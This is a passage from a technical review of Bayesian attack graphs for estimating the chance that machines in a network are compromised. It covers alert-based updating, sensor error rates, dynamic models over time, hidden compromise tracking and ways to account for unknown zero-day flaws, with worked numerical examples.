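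The guarantee applies only if each arrow works or fails independently and a single route is enough to reach a node. The four-node file transfer example meets these conditions, but an exploit that requires two uncertain privileges does not. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that even approximating probabilities is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general, so a method this efficient is unlikely to exist for every attack graph.

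The guarantee also covers only the attacker's chance of success. If that chance is 0.999, an estimate 1% too low gives 0.989, which makes the target's chance of staying safe appear to be 0.011 instead of 0.001. Feng and Guo showed that estimating the chance of staying safe to within a small relative error is as hard as another counting problem for which researchers expect no efficient approximation.

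Other recent work makes attack graphs easier to generate or analyse, but does not calculate the same probabilities. Palma and Angelini (2023), in *It Is Time To Steer*, sample attack paths with random walks, so an analyst can study a partial graph, with a measure of its statistical reliability, before the full graph is ready. Their program can then focus on paths that match the analyst's query, such as those with a high impact. Each walk chooses the next machine with equal probability, so the share of walks that reach a machine is not the probability that an attacker compromises it. Li and Hale's state-based graph for an artificial network of 150 computers took up 13.5 gigabytes before any probabilities were calculated.

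Automatic construction may also make Bayesian attack graphs easier to use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes Malcoda, a system that collects data from a company's security products, builds an acyclic Bayesian graph and calculates the risk to each machine. In a test on a virtual company network, it finished quickly, and its probabilities followed the alerts from intrusion detection software. This test was more realistic than one on a random graph, but less realistic than one on a working company network.

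### From nodes to machines

Graphs with the same number of nodes can represent very different numbers of machines. Matthews and colleagues' estimate works out at about 20 nodes per machine, so the 3,000-node graph that loopy belief propagation solved in a minute would represent about 150 machines. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that graphs with thousands of nodes can represent tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. This is plausible only if the analyst combines similar machines into one node, as Muñoz-González and colleagues do for the staff computers in one of their examples. They cite research on real networks in which grouping machines by their connections produced as few as one group per hundred machines.

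Combining machines into one node can understate the risk if the analyst keeps the probability for a single machine. Suppose 200 laptops each have an independent 0.05 chance of compromise through a malicious attachment. The chance that the attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 0.9999, and the combined node needs this probability.

The running times for graphs of 130 to 15,000 nodes all come from artificial graphs. Muñoz-González and colleagues stated in 2016 that no public collection of attack graphs from real systems existed. They expect real graphs to fall between their random graphs and those with subnetworks. If so, the practical limit for a junction tree could be from about 100 nodes to more than 1,000. An analyst can check whether a junction tree is practical for a particular graph by choosing an elimination order and counting the variables in the largest cluster,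 before the program fills in any tables.

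## How do intrusion alerts change the probabilities?

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic or activity on a machine and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. An alert is evidence about one node of a Bayesian attack graph, and the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to compute posterior probabilities for the other nodes from it. This calculation is routine when the evidence is certain. Real alerts can be false, repeated or missing, so the analyst also needs a model of the detection system's errors.

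### Updating the four-node example

Suppose an administrator confirms that an attacker has full control of the file transfer server, so node A is true. The shell service flaw, C, always gives full control once exploited, so

P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / P(A) = 1 × 0.49 / 0.606 = 0.81.

For B, the overflow in the file transfer program, the calculation has to allow for the attacker that B and C share. If B is true, a remote attacker must be present, so C has a probability of 0.70 and A has a probability of 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.895. Therefore

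P(B | A) = 0.895 × 0.595 / 0.606 = 0.88,

up from 0.595. The probability of D, the remote attacker, rises from 0.7 to 1, because nobody else in this graph can gain A.

Poolsappasit and colleagues also get 0.81 for C, but when they average over the states of B, they use B's marginal probability instead of its probability given C. This doesn't change the result for C, because A is certain whenever C is true. Applying the same steps to B would give 0.81 instead of the correct 0.88.

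Evidence also changes the probabilities of later steps in an attack. If an attacker who controls the file transfer server can take over a backup server with probability 0.5 (an illustrative number), confirming that the file transfer server is compromised raises the backup server's probability of compromise from 0.303 to 0.5. In the small company network that Muñoz-González and colleagues analysed in 2016, an alert on the mail server raises the database server's probability of compromise only from 79.9% to 84.8%, because the mail server was already likely to be compromised.

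Finding one cause can also make another less likely, an effect called explaining away. If investigators who know about A then find that the attacker exploited C, the probability of B falls from 0.88 to 0.85, because C is enough to explain the loss of the server. The fall was larger in the office example, where the two causes were independent. If the investigators rule out C, B becomes certain. Finding C can instead raise the probability of B if the investigators don't yet know about A. In that case it rises from 0.595 to 0.85, because the exploit of C means that an attacker is present.

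### Combining several pieces of evidence

Poolsappasit and colleagues simplify the calculation for several pieces of evidence by stating that they are mutually independent. They multiply the marginal probabilities of the observed nodes to get the probability of the evidence as a whole. Suppose investigators observe both B and C and want the probability of D. The shortcut gives

P(D | B, C) = 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.7 / (0.595 × 0.49) = 1.43,

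which is impossible. The numerator is correct, because B and C are independent once we know that the attacker is present. The denominator repeats the error that the shortcut for loops makes: it gives 0.292 for the joint probability of B and C, which is really 0.4165. Dividing by 0.4165 gives the exact answer, 1.

An analyst could keep the results between 0 and 1 by calculating the numerator for both states of the node and scaling the two values to add up to 1. This works for D but not in general. If the evidence is A and C, the scaled shortcut gives B a probability of 0.97, while the exact answer is 0.85. The shortcut counts A as further support for B, although C already explains A. The safe method is to divide the joint probability of the node and the evidence by the probability of the evidence, calculating both from the full network, as the junction tree does.

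Evidence can raise a posterior probability to exactly 1 only if the conditional probability tables contain zeros. Poolsappasit and colleagues mark two attack incidents on the mail server of their test network, one of them a port scan that requires full control of that server, yet the probability of full control stays below 1. They explain that an administrator may replace the zeros with small positive numbers, which weaken the effect of evidence on a node's parents. In the four-node example, suppose for illustration that A has a probability of 0.05 when neither B nor C is true. Evidence of A then raises the probability of D to 0.98 instead of 1.

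### Sensors that make mistakes

The examples so far treat an alert as proof. Li, Ou and Rajagopalan (2010) point out that intrusion detection systems raise many false alarms, which makes alerts hard to interpret, and that some attacks trigger no alert at all. *Using Bayesian Networks for Cyber Security Analysis* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2010) handles both problems by adding a separate node for the alert, with an arrow running to it from the actual state. The alert node's table contains the detection rate d, which is the chance of an alert if the state is true, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the chance of an alert if the state is false. The analyst sets the alert node to what the sensor reported and leaves the actual state uncertain.

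If a node has probability p before the alert, its probability afterwards is

P(compromised | alert) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Take an illustrative sensor with d = 0.8 and f = 0.05:

| Probability before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.606 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

In the last row, each machine has a 0.01 chance of compromise, so about 100 of 10,000 machines are compromised, and 80 of those produce alerts. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms, so only 80 of 575 alerts are genuine. In the first row, an alert on the file transfer server raises the probability of C from 0.49 to 0.78, slightly less than the 0.81 it would reach if A were certain.

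An alert's effect also depends on which node it is placed under. A network sensor that recognises an attack packet has detected an attempt, which may have failed. Xie and colleagues therefore add an "attack action node" to important exploits. The node is true if the attacker is trying the exploit, and an administrator can raise its prior probability when similar attacks have appeared elsewhere. The exploit can succeed only if this node and all the other preconditions are true. A packet sensor goes below the action node, while a monitor that checks whether files have changed goes below the node for the exploit's result.

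Suppose an attacker already meets the other preconditions, tries an exploit with probability 0.1 and succeeds in 40% of attempts (illustrative numbers). With the sensor above, an alert raises the probability of an attempt to 0.64 and the probability of success to 0.64 × 0.4, or about 0.26. If an analyst instead made the alert a child of the machine's compromise node, the probability of success would be 0.40.

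### Putting the error rate in the compromise table

Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed a different method in 2015. They add the sensor's error rate, pₑ, to the table of the compromised node itself. For an OR node, the rule becomes

P(X | parents) = 1 − (1 − pₑ) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ),

so X has probability pₑ even if none of its parents is true. This is the noisy-OR rule with a leak probability. The formula treats the sensor's mistakes as another way for the attacker to get in.

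With pₑ = 0.05 (an illustrative value), a machine that no attacker can reach has a 5% probability of compromise. A second machine, which can be attacked only from the first by an exploit that works 90% of the time, has a probability of about 9%. Installing a worse sensor would make both machines appear less secure even before any alert. The formula also doesn't account for missed attacks, since pₑ can only increase the probability of compromise.

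When an alert arrives, the method works better for earlier steps than for later ones. The extra term allows for false alarms, so the parents' probabilities rise less than they would with certain evidence. But the analyst still sets the node itself to true, so the probabilities for the machines beyond it are calculated as if the attacker had certainly reached it. If the node's prior marginal probability was 0.01, an alert from the illustrative sensor would justify raising it to only 0.14. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated the formula in 2016 but also mentioned Xie and colleagues' separate alert node as an alternative. The separate node is the better choice because it represents the alert separately from the attack.

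### Silence, repeated alerts and evasion

The absence of an alert from a working sensor is also evidence. In the first row of the table, it lowers the probability from 0.606 to 0.24. If there is no sensor, or the sensor is switched off, the probability stays at 0.606. Aguessy and colleagues model this distinction by setting every deployed sensor to "no alert" until it raises one and leaving the state unset where no sensor exists.

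The more reliable a sensor is, the more its silence lowers the probability of compromise. Aguessy and colleagues assume by default that a sensor misses 1% of successful attacks and gives false alarms 5% of the time. With those rates, silence would lower the probability from 0.606 to about 0.02. That estimate is far too low if the attacker knows how to avoid the sensor. If the detection rate for such an attacker is 0.1 (an illustrative value), silence lowers the probability only to 0.59. If half of all attackers are detected at that rate and the other half at 80%, the result is 0.47. A detection rate measured on careless attackers should therefore not be applied to careful ones.

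Treating repeated alerts as independent can overstate the probability of compromise. Each alert from the illustrative sensor multiplies the odds of compromise by d / f = 16. Starting from a probability of 0.01, three independent alerts would raise it to 0.98. But if one harmless file update triggers the same rule three times, the alerts provide no more information than a single one, and the probability should be 0.14. The same error is harder to notice when two different sensors react to one harmless event. The analyst can avoid it by representing that event as a shared parent of both alerts.

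Alert correlation, which groups low-level alerts that belong to the same event or attack, removes much of this repetition. Xie and colleagues use only correlated alerts as evidence, and acknowledge that these can still be false. The rates in the alert node's table should then describe the correlation program's output instead of the raw sensor's.

Some correlation programs use an attack graph and discard alerts that fit none of its paths. This reduces false alarms, but the program would also discard alerts from an attack through a flaw missing from the graph. *Using Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Identification of Zero-Day Attack Paths* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2018) addresses the harder problem of finding attacks that use unknown flaws.

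### Should the model assume that an attacker is present?

Poolsappasit and colleagues give the attacker's starting node a probability of 0.7. Muñoz-González and colleagues fix it at 1 because the node represents only attackers' control of their own machines. They argue that a lower value gives misleading results when evidence arrives.

Their example is the two-host network from the previous section, in which host 2 may come to trust host 1 (node E) or, by a separate route, the attacker's own machine (node D). If the starting node has probability 1, evidence of E leaves the probability of D at 0.8. If the starting node has probability 0.7, the same evidence raises the probability of D from 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to 0.8. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this rise misleading because E provides no evidence that the attacker took the route to D.

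The rise is a correct inference. Before the evidence, there was a 30% chance that nobody was attacking. Only an attacker can make E true, so the evidence rules out that possibility, and every attack that an intruder might have tried becomes more likely. The probability that an attacker who is present gains D was already 0.8. Muñoz-González and colleagues observe that the posterior probabilities are the same for both starting values, so the two models differ only in the probabilities they give before the evidence.

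The starting value matters much more when alerts can be false. Suppose the illustrative sensor raises an alert about the file transfer server:

| Probability that an attacker is present | Server compromised, before the alert | Server compromised, after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.606 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.12 |

If the probability that an attacker is present is set to 1, the model will treat almost every alarm on this server as genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues could ignore this problem in 2015 because they assumed that the detection system raises no false alarms, or that someone has already investigated and discarded them. Setting the probability to 1 is reasonable for planning, when an administrator wants to know how far an attacker would get, but interpreting unconfirmed alerts requires a realistic estimate of how often attackers are present.

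Muñoz-González and colleagues also recommend separate copies of the starting node when its probability is below 1, but the copies can then distort the results. With independent copies at 0.7, evidence that the attacker reached E would leave the probability of D at 0.56, even though that evidence shows the attacker exists. Separate copies make sense if they represent different attackers who act independently.

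Their other, stronger objection is that a single starting probability is a subjective average over different kinds of attacker, and an administrator has little data from which to choose it. Aguessy and colleagues suggest taking it from a formal risk assessment, and use 0.7 for the internet and 0.1 for each internal machine. When they varied these and the model's other settings, only the probability for internal machines changed the order in which the model ranked machines by risk.

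### Tests with alerts

Xie and colleagues tested their model on a simulated network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. They wrote a sequence of 23 events, some malicious and some harmless, and ran six experiments with different combinations of false, late and missed alerts. At several points they compared the model's probabilities with the true state of the network, and they judged most of them reasonably close.

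The details of the first experiment are less reassuring. After an alert about a failed attack on the web server, the model gave an 83% probability that the server was compromised, although the attacker had not yet compromised anything. The probability was still 83% after the attacker took over the server, because the second alert was late. The file server's probability later rose from 43% to 53%. The attacker controlled that server by then, but the increase came from an alert about a file that a legitimate user had changed. After an alert about a malicious program on the file server, the model gave a 60% probability that the workstation was compromised, although nobody had yet run the program there. Once an alert reported that the program was running, the probability rose to 100%, which was correct.

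Some of the model's inferences were useful. The attacker could have altered the shared files in two ways, and the model assigned a higher probability to the correct one (69%, against 58% for the other). It also assigned an 85% probability to an alert that the sensor should have raised but had not. However, a handful of scripted attacks cannot show whether machines given an 83% probability of compromise are compromised 83% of the time.

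Aguessy and colleagues used a network of 11 virtual machines with about a hundred vulnerabilities and a three-step attack. With no alerts, no machine had a significant risk of compromise. Each correct alert raised the probabilities of the steps before and after it, and after three alerts all three victims had a probability of compromise above 75%. When the second alert was missing, the probabilities were lower than with all three alerts but higher than after the first alone, so an operator would still have had reason to investigate.

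They also simulated seven-step attacks on random networks of up to 70 machines. A probability threshold of 50% separated the compromised machines from the healthy ones, but these simulations contained no false or missed alerts. In the smaller network, they varied the rates of false and missed alerts from 0 to 30%. The ranking of machines did not change, although a higher false-alarm rate noticeably lowered some probabilities. The stable ranking is encouraging for deciding which machine to inspect first, but it comes from six scenarios on one network.

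*SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers that combine attack graphs with intrusion detection. Researchers build attack graphs from alerts in 46 of them, use a graph inside the detector in 19, and use one to check or interpret the detector's output in 29, with some papers doing two of these. Better data are hard to find. Many researchers test their methods on DARPA2000, which contains only distributed denial-of-service attacks and does not describe the network's layout. Without the layout, nobody can build the graph of machines to which the posterior probabilities should apply. Others use simulations or data they made themselves, which makes their results hard to compare.

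Agiollo and colleagues found that most researchers prefer detectors that match traffic against known attack patterns, because each pattern is easy to link to a step in the graph. A detector that reports only unusual behaviour is harder to link to a particular node. Of the 19 papers with a graph inside the detector, only three explicitly support graphs of more than 100 nodes. Most researchers also assume that analysts combine the graph and the detector once and then leave them unchanged, although the network and the attacks against it keep changing.

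## How do the probabilities change as time passes?

A probability of compromise is incomplete without a time period, because an attacker who fails this month can try again next month. The attack graphs described so far do not specify a time period, and they assume that the attacker tries each exploit only once.

### A chain of three steps

Suppose an attacker needs three exploits in a row to reach a database. Each month, the attacker completes the current step with probability 0.2, and can complete at most one step a month. These numbers are illustrative. Each month, 80% of the probability in each column of the table stays where it is and 20% moves one column to the right, until it reaches the last:

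| After month | No steps done | One step | Two steps | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 0.069 | 0.206 | 0.283 | 0.442 |

A static graph with 0.2 on each arrow gives 0.2³ = 0.008, the chance that the attacker succeeds at every step on the first try. Over twelve months, the attacker reaches the database if at least three of the months bring a success. The probability of this is

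1 − (0.8¹² + 12 × 0.2 × 0.8¹¹ + 66 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁰) = 0.44.

Multiplying the yearly probabilities of the three steps greatly overestimates the chance that an attacker completes them all within a year. The chance of completing a given step within twelve months is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 0.93, and multiplying three of these gives 0.81. This calculation allows twelve months for every step, but the attacker cannot start the second step before finishing the first. It would be correct for three attackers who each worked on a different step at the same time.

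The length of the time step also affects the answer. If the attacker still had a 0.2 chance of finishing any exploit within a month, but could start the next one immediately instead of waiting for the next month, the yearly probability would be about 0.50.

### A copy of the graph for each time step

A dynamic Bayesian network extends this calculation to a whole attack graph. It contains a copy of the graph for each time step, with arrows from nodes in one copy to nodes in the next. The analyst supplies the probabilities for the first copy and a rule for moving from one copy to the next:

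P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) = P(Xₜ¹ | parents of Xₜ¹) × … × P(Xₜⁿ | parents of Xₜⁿ),

where Xₜ is the state of all n nodes at step t, and a node's parents may be in the same copy or the previous one. The next state normally depends only on the current one, as in other Markov models. If the same tables apply at every step, the analyst has to specify only two copies, however long the period.

Time steps can also remove directed cycles. If attackers can move between machines X and Y in both directions, X's state in March depends on Y's state in February, and Y's state in March depends on X's state in February. No arrow points back in time, so neither machine can be the original cause of its own compromise.

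However, each new copy normally gives the attacker another attempt at every exploit, even one that can never work on the server's version of the program. The analyst can prevent this by adding a variable for the version, which keeps its value from one copy to the next until somebody updates the program.

### Scores that change

In *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network*, Frigault, Wang and colleagues (2008) used time steps to model vulnerabilities that become easier or harder to exploit. They multiplied the CVSS base score by three CVSS temporal metrics, which describe the available exploit code, the available remedy and confidence in the report of the flaw. The multiplier for exploit code is 0.85 if nobody has shown that an exploit works, 0.9 for a proof of concept, 0.95 for functional code and 1 at the highest level. Dividing the result by ten gives the exploit's probability,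 so the method still has the weakness of treating a severity score as a chance of success.

In one example, an attacker must exploit a flaw with a base score of 7.5 and then another with a base score of 10. The probability of each exploit is the base score divided by 10, then multiplied by 0.85 because nobody has yet shown that the exploit works. This gives about 0.64 for the first exploit and 0.85 for the second, so the attacker completes both in the first time step with probability 0.54.

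For later steps, Frigault and colleagues use a simple rule. An exploit that has succeeded once stays true with probability 1, and any other exploit keeps its ordinary probability. After the first step, there is a 0.10 chance that only the first exploit has succeeded and a 0.36 chance that neither has. By the end of the second step, the probability that both have succeeded is therefore

0.54 + 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.54 = 0.82.

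They don't say how long a step lasts, so this rise from 0.54 to 0.82 could take a day or a year.

The next table extends the example to two hypothetical changes before the second step, and compares the dynamic network with a static graph that an analyst recomputes from the new scores:

| Change before the second step | Recomputed static graph | Dynamic network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.82 |
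| Exploit code for both flaws reaches the highest level | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| The administrator patches both flaws | 0 | 0.54 |

The last row assumes that the administrator installs the patches on these machines. The CVSS metric for remedies records only whether a fix exists, and the three temporal multipliers together can lower a score by at most about a third, so a model that relied on them would still give the patched flaws a substantial chance of exploitation. The analyst therefore has to record the patch status of each machine separately.

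The 0.54 in the last row also depends on what a node represents. Frigault and colleagues justify their rule by suggesting that a successful exploit leads to more exploits of the same vulnerability, but this is no longer true once the vulnerability is patched. The rule still makes sense if the node represents a privilege that the attacker has gained and keeps.

A vendor that maintains the scores can also use the same network in reverse, to update a score from reported incidents. If the incidents suggest that attackers exploit the first flaw with probability 0.66, the multiplier should be 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88, which lies between the levels for unproven exploits and proofs of concept. The model uses the previous level to help choose between them, so one noisy estimate is less likely to change the score. Frigault and colleagues illustrated both uses with small examples and left experiments on real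 networks for future work.

### Is it enough to recompute a static graph?

Muñoz-González and colleagues consider the dynamic model unnecessary. They argue that exploit probabilities change over days or weeks, which is slow enough to treat them as constant during an analysis. They would rather recompute a static graph after a change than make the model more complex. They set an exploit's probability to zero if an administrator patches the flaw during an attack. If someone discovers a new flaw, a new graph is needed.

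This works well for an intrusion that lasts a few hours, because the scores will barely change in that time. It also works when an administrator wants to know whether a new attacker could get in tomorrow. It fails when an attacker may have got in before the change. The recomputed graph in the table gives a probability of 0 after the patches, although there is a 0.54 chance that an attacker already has the privilege. A patch closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has installed another way in or copied passwords.

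The analyst could carry the old probabilities over into the new graph, but would need the joint distribution as well as the separate probability for each node. In the example, the first exploit has succeeded with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.54. Treating these as independent would give a 0.20 chance that the second has succeeded without the first, which is impossible. An analyst who carries over the joint distribution is in effect using a dynamic Bayesian network.

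Recomputing also gives too little information about a race between attackers and administrators. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw, and an attacker has a 0.02 chance of exploiting it on each of the first three days. Exploit code then becomes public, and the daily chance rises to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that the attacker gets in before the patch depends on when the administrator installs it:

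- At the end of day 3, it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06.
- At the end of day 5, it is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.8², or about 0.40.
- At the end of day 10, it is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.80.

A static graph recomputed after the patch gives a probability of 0 in all three cases. Recomputing it every day shows the danger rising on day 4, but an administrator deciding whether to search the server for intruders needs the accumulated probability.

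### Tracking hidden compromise

The dynamic models described so far forecast an attack without observing it. Other researchers combine time steps with monitoring to estimate which machines an attacker controls at each moment. They use hidden Markov models, in which the analyst sees alerts but not the true state of the network.

Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2015), in *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs*, describe an attack that spreads through the graph like an infection. At each step, the attacker may gain any node that has no parents, with a probability specific to that node. The attacker can gain an AND node only after holding all of its parents at the previous step, and an OR node only after holding at least one. The model combines exploit probabilities using the usual product and noisy-OR rules. The defender can interrupt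 the attack by switching off services, and the model is mainly used to choose when to do so.

Kazeminajafabadi, Ghoreishi and Imani (2024), in *Optimal Detection for Bayesian Attack Graphs under Uncertainty in Monitoring and Reimaging*, add the possibility that cleaning a machine fails. If machine j is clean and nobody intervenes, the attacker compromises it in the next step with probability

ρⱼ + (1 − ρⱼ) × sⱼ.

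Here ρⱼ is the chance of a successful attack from outside, and sⱼ is the chance of a successful attack from machines already compromised, under the AND or OR rule. A compromised machine stays compromised unless the defenders clean it. If they clean machine j, the model multiplies the machine's probability of being compromised in the next step by α, the chance that the cleaning fails. Patching a machine remotely is cheap but may miss a new kind of attack. Reinstalling all its software usually works, but can fail if the attacker has stolen the passwords.

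Both models have the same kind of observation rule. A compromised machine that the defenders monitor produces an alert with probability 1 − q and escapes notice with probability q. A clean machine never produces an alert, so a single alert proves that the machine is compromised, which was not true of the alerts in the previous section.

The program repeats two calculations at each step. It first predicts the new state x from every possible old state x′, and then applies Bayes' theorem to the alerts:

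P(x before new alerts) = Σ P(x | x′) × P(x′),

P(x after new alerts) ∝ P(new alerts | x) × P(x before new alerts).

The symbol ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1.

Consider one machine that is clean at the start. An attacker compromises it with probability 0.2 each month, and the sensor misses a compromise with probability 0.2 (illustrative numbers). The prediction for the first month is 0.2. If there is no alert, the probability falls to

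0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.048.

The prediction for the second month starts from this value and rises to 0.238, and another month without an alert lowers it to 0.059. If the sensor continues to raise no alerts, the probability after each monthly check levels off at about 0.06. Without a sensor, the probability would reach 0.49 after three months.

The low figure depends on the assumption that the sensor has an independent chance to detect the intruder every month, which is wrong for an attacker who can evade the sensor. The analyst could add a hidden variable for the attacker's ability to evade it and keep that variable's value the same over time.

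If the sensor does raise an alert, the probability rises to 1. Reinstalling the machine with α = 0.2 then lowers the probability to 0.2 the next month, so the defenders should keep watching the machine.

### How well does the tracking work?

Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues classify a node as compromised if its probability of compromise is above 0.5, and they prove that this rule minimises the expected number of errors. If three machines have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, the rule classifies only the first as compromised, and the expected number of errors is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55. The rule gives equal weight to a missed intruder and a false alarm, so a company that would suffer much more from a missed intruder should investigate the second machine too.

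A test of the method used a ten-node graph adapted from Poolsappasit and colleagues and averaged the results over 100 simulated runs. The initial estimate gave equal probability to all 1,024 combinations of compromised and clean nodes. At each step, the defenders cleaned two random nodes. Monitoring had a 20% chance of missing a compromise, and cleaning had a 20% chance of failing. Accuracy improved for six or seven steps and then stayed roughly level. It was higher when the defenders monitored eight nodes than when they monitored two.

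Detection was most accurate when nobody cleaned any machines. In that case every node eventually became compromised and stayed that way, so a program that always reported "compromised" would also have done well. Errors were largest when cleaning had about a 50% chance of failure, because the result of each cleaning was then most uncertain.

These tests show how well the method performs when its assumptions are true. The attacks were simulated, and the program was given the actual chances of infection, missed detection and failed cleaning. In a real network, an analyst would have to estimate these chances for each time step.

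The exact method is also hard to apply to large networks. It uses a table with a row and a column for every possible state of the network, so n nodes require 2^(2n) entries. That is about a million entries for ten nodes and about a trillion for twenty. Miehling and colleagues reduce the number of states by assuming that the graph contains only AND nodes and that the attacker never holds a node without its prerequisites. A chain of twenty nodes then has 21 possible states instead of about a million. As a result, the model cannot represent an attacker who keeps control of a second machine after the defenders have cleaned the first.

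Defenders can direct limited monitoring to where it is most useful. Kazeminajafabadi and Imani (2023), in *Optimal monitoring and attack detection of networks modeled by Bayesian attack graphs*, propose checking additional nodes whenever the expected error exceeds a level chosen by the user. *Optimal Joint Defense and Monitoring for Networks Security under Uncertainty* (2024) uses a similar model to choose both monitoring and defences.

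*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* applies the tracking method to a network small enough for exact calculation, with four agents and 16 possible combinations of compromised and clean agents. The agents are mobile and search for a moving target that can feed false data to two of them. At each step, the program estimates which agents are compromised and ignores their measurements. The remaining agents then search the area that the target could have reached since the last trustworthy measurement.

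The agents found the target in all 250 simulated runs. In 146 runs, an agent that was immune to attack found it first, and the median time was 39 seconds. In the other 104, a vulnerable agent found it first and the others had to find it again, which raised the median to 52 seconds. Without attack detection, the agents became confident about a false position while the real target escaped. The perfect success rate is partly due to the design, because two of the four agents could never be compromised, so the group always had reliable measurements.

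## How are attack steps represented that match no listed vulnerability?

An analyst can represent an unlisted attack step by giving a node a small probability of compromise that doesn't depend on any listed exploit, or by adding nodes for the flaw, password or person that the step relies on. Scanners find only catalogued flaws, so they miss zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers know about before the software's vendor does. They also miss the employee who opens a malicious attachment and the administrator who copies a database to sell it. Muñoz-González and colleagues leave unknown flaws, social engineering and insiders out of their main model. Analysts can easily add these steps to a graph but will have trouble justifying the probabilities they assign.

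### Leak probabilities

A leak probability λ represents attack steps that use an unlisted vulnerability. In the noisy-OR rule, it acts like one more exploit that is always available, so an OR node with no true parents has probability λ instead of 0. A sensor's error rate enters the formula in the same way, but λ is the probability of a real attack. For an AND node, the unknown flaw is an alternative to the whole listed attack, so the node has probability λ when any of its parents is false.

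Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested in 2015 that an analyst could instead give each condition an extra parent node with no parents of its own. If the extra node is true with probability z and its exploit succeeds with probability q, the result is the same as a leak of z × q. The separate node is more flexible because the analyst can raise z after a report that attackers are using a new flaw in the affected software.

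Both versions allow the attacker to take a machine that nothing under the attacker's control can contact. In the office example, the database accepts connections only from the file server, and the file server only from the web server and the staff computer. The table shows the effect of an illustrative leak of 0.05 at the file server and the database:

| Model | File server | Database |
|---|---|---|
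| No leak | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Leak at both nodes | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Leak only if the attacker controls a machine that can connect | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The last row is more realistic for unknown software flaws, because exploiting most of them still requires a connection. The analyst represents this by making the unknown exploit an AND node that requires both the flaw and control of a suitable machine.

However, an unconditional leak is useful when investigators find something the graph rules out. Suppose they confirm that an attacker controls the file server and that neither the web server nor the staff computer was ever compromised. Without a leak, this evidence has probability 0, so Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero. The model in the last row has the same problem. A small unconditional leak allows for a route that the analyst left out of the graph, such as a forgotten network cable.

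### Choosing the number

Muñoz-González and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had found no method in the literature for estimating leak probabilities other than asking the network administrator for a subjective judgement. Few administrators could explain why they chose a leak probability of 0.01 over 0.001, but the difference matters in a large network. If each of 200 machines has an independent leak probability of 0.01, the chance that the attacker gains at least one of them without any listed exploit is 1 − 0.99^200, or 0.87. With a leak probability of 0.001, it is 0.18.

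A better estimate would start with the attackers' supply of unknown flaws. Suppose a group finds usable flaws in a product at an average rate of r per year, and each stays unknown to the vendor for an average of L years. The group then holds r × L of them on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance that it holds at least one is

1 − e^(−r × L).

With an illustrative rate of one flaw every ten years and a lifetime of six months, the probability that at least one flaw exists at a given time is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 0.05. The analyst would still have to multiply this by the chance that the exploit works on the target.

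Public counts of zero-day attacks can't supply r directly because they include only detected attacks and combine many products and attackers. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) mentions more relevant research, including an estimate of how many zero-day vulnerabilities exist on a single day and studies of vulnerabilities' life cycles and the effort needed to develop new exploits. This research all dates from 2012 or earlier, so it doesn't reflect the AI tools that now search code for flaws.

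These tools could raise or lower the leak probability. If they triple the attackers' rate of discovery in the example, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.14. If vendors also use similar tools and cut the average lifetime of a flaw from six months to two, it falls back to 0.05. An analyst therefore needs evidence about both the attackers' discovery rate and the lifetime of flaws, not just a count of the flaws that AI systems have found.

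### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

Wang and colleagues count unknown vulnerabilities instead of estimating their probability. Their metric, k-zero-day safety, is the smallest number of different unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker would need to reach a target. A higher k means a safer network, because an attacker is less likely to have that many usable flaws available at once.

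Suppose an attacker has to take over three hosts in a row, each through its remote-login program. If all three hosts run the same program, the attacker needs only one unknown flaw, so k = 1. If they run three unrelated programs, the attacker needs three, so k = 3. Assuming for illustration that the attacker has a usable flaw in any given program with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of taking over all three hosts is 0.05 if the programs are the same and 0.05³ = 0.000125 if they differ.

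A Bayesian attack graph with a separate leak for each host would give 0.000125 in both cases, which is 400 times too low when the programs are the same. Using one parent node for each product, connected to every host that runs it, corrects this error. Even then, the calculated probability for different programs is too low if a skilled attacker is likely to know of several flaws at once.

Wang and colleagues define a zero-day exploit without knowing anything about the flaw. It requires a service on the target host, a network connection to that host and a privilege on the machine where the attack starts. It yields the privileges with which the service runs. A second type of exploit raises the attacker's privileges on a host already under attack. For a target a,

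k(a) = the minimum, over all attack sequences that reach a, of the number of distinct zero-day exploits in the sequence.

Two exploits count as one if they use the same vulnerability. They also count as one if the first takes over a service and the second turns control of that service into full control of the same host, unless the host isolates the service. Exploits of known flaws don't count.

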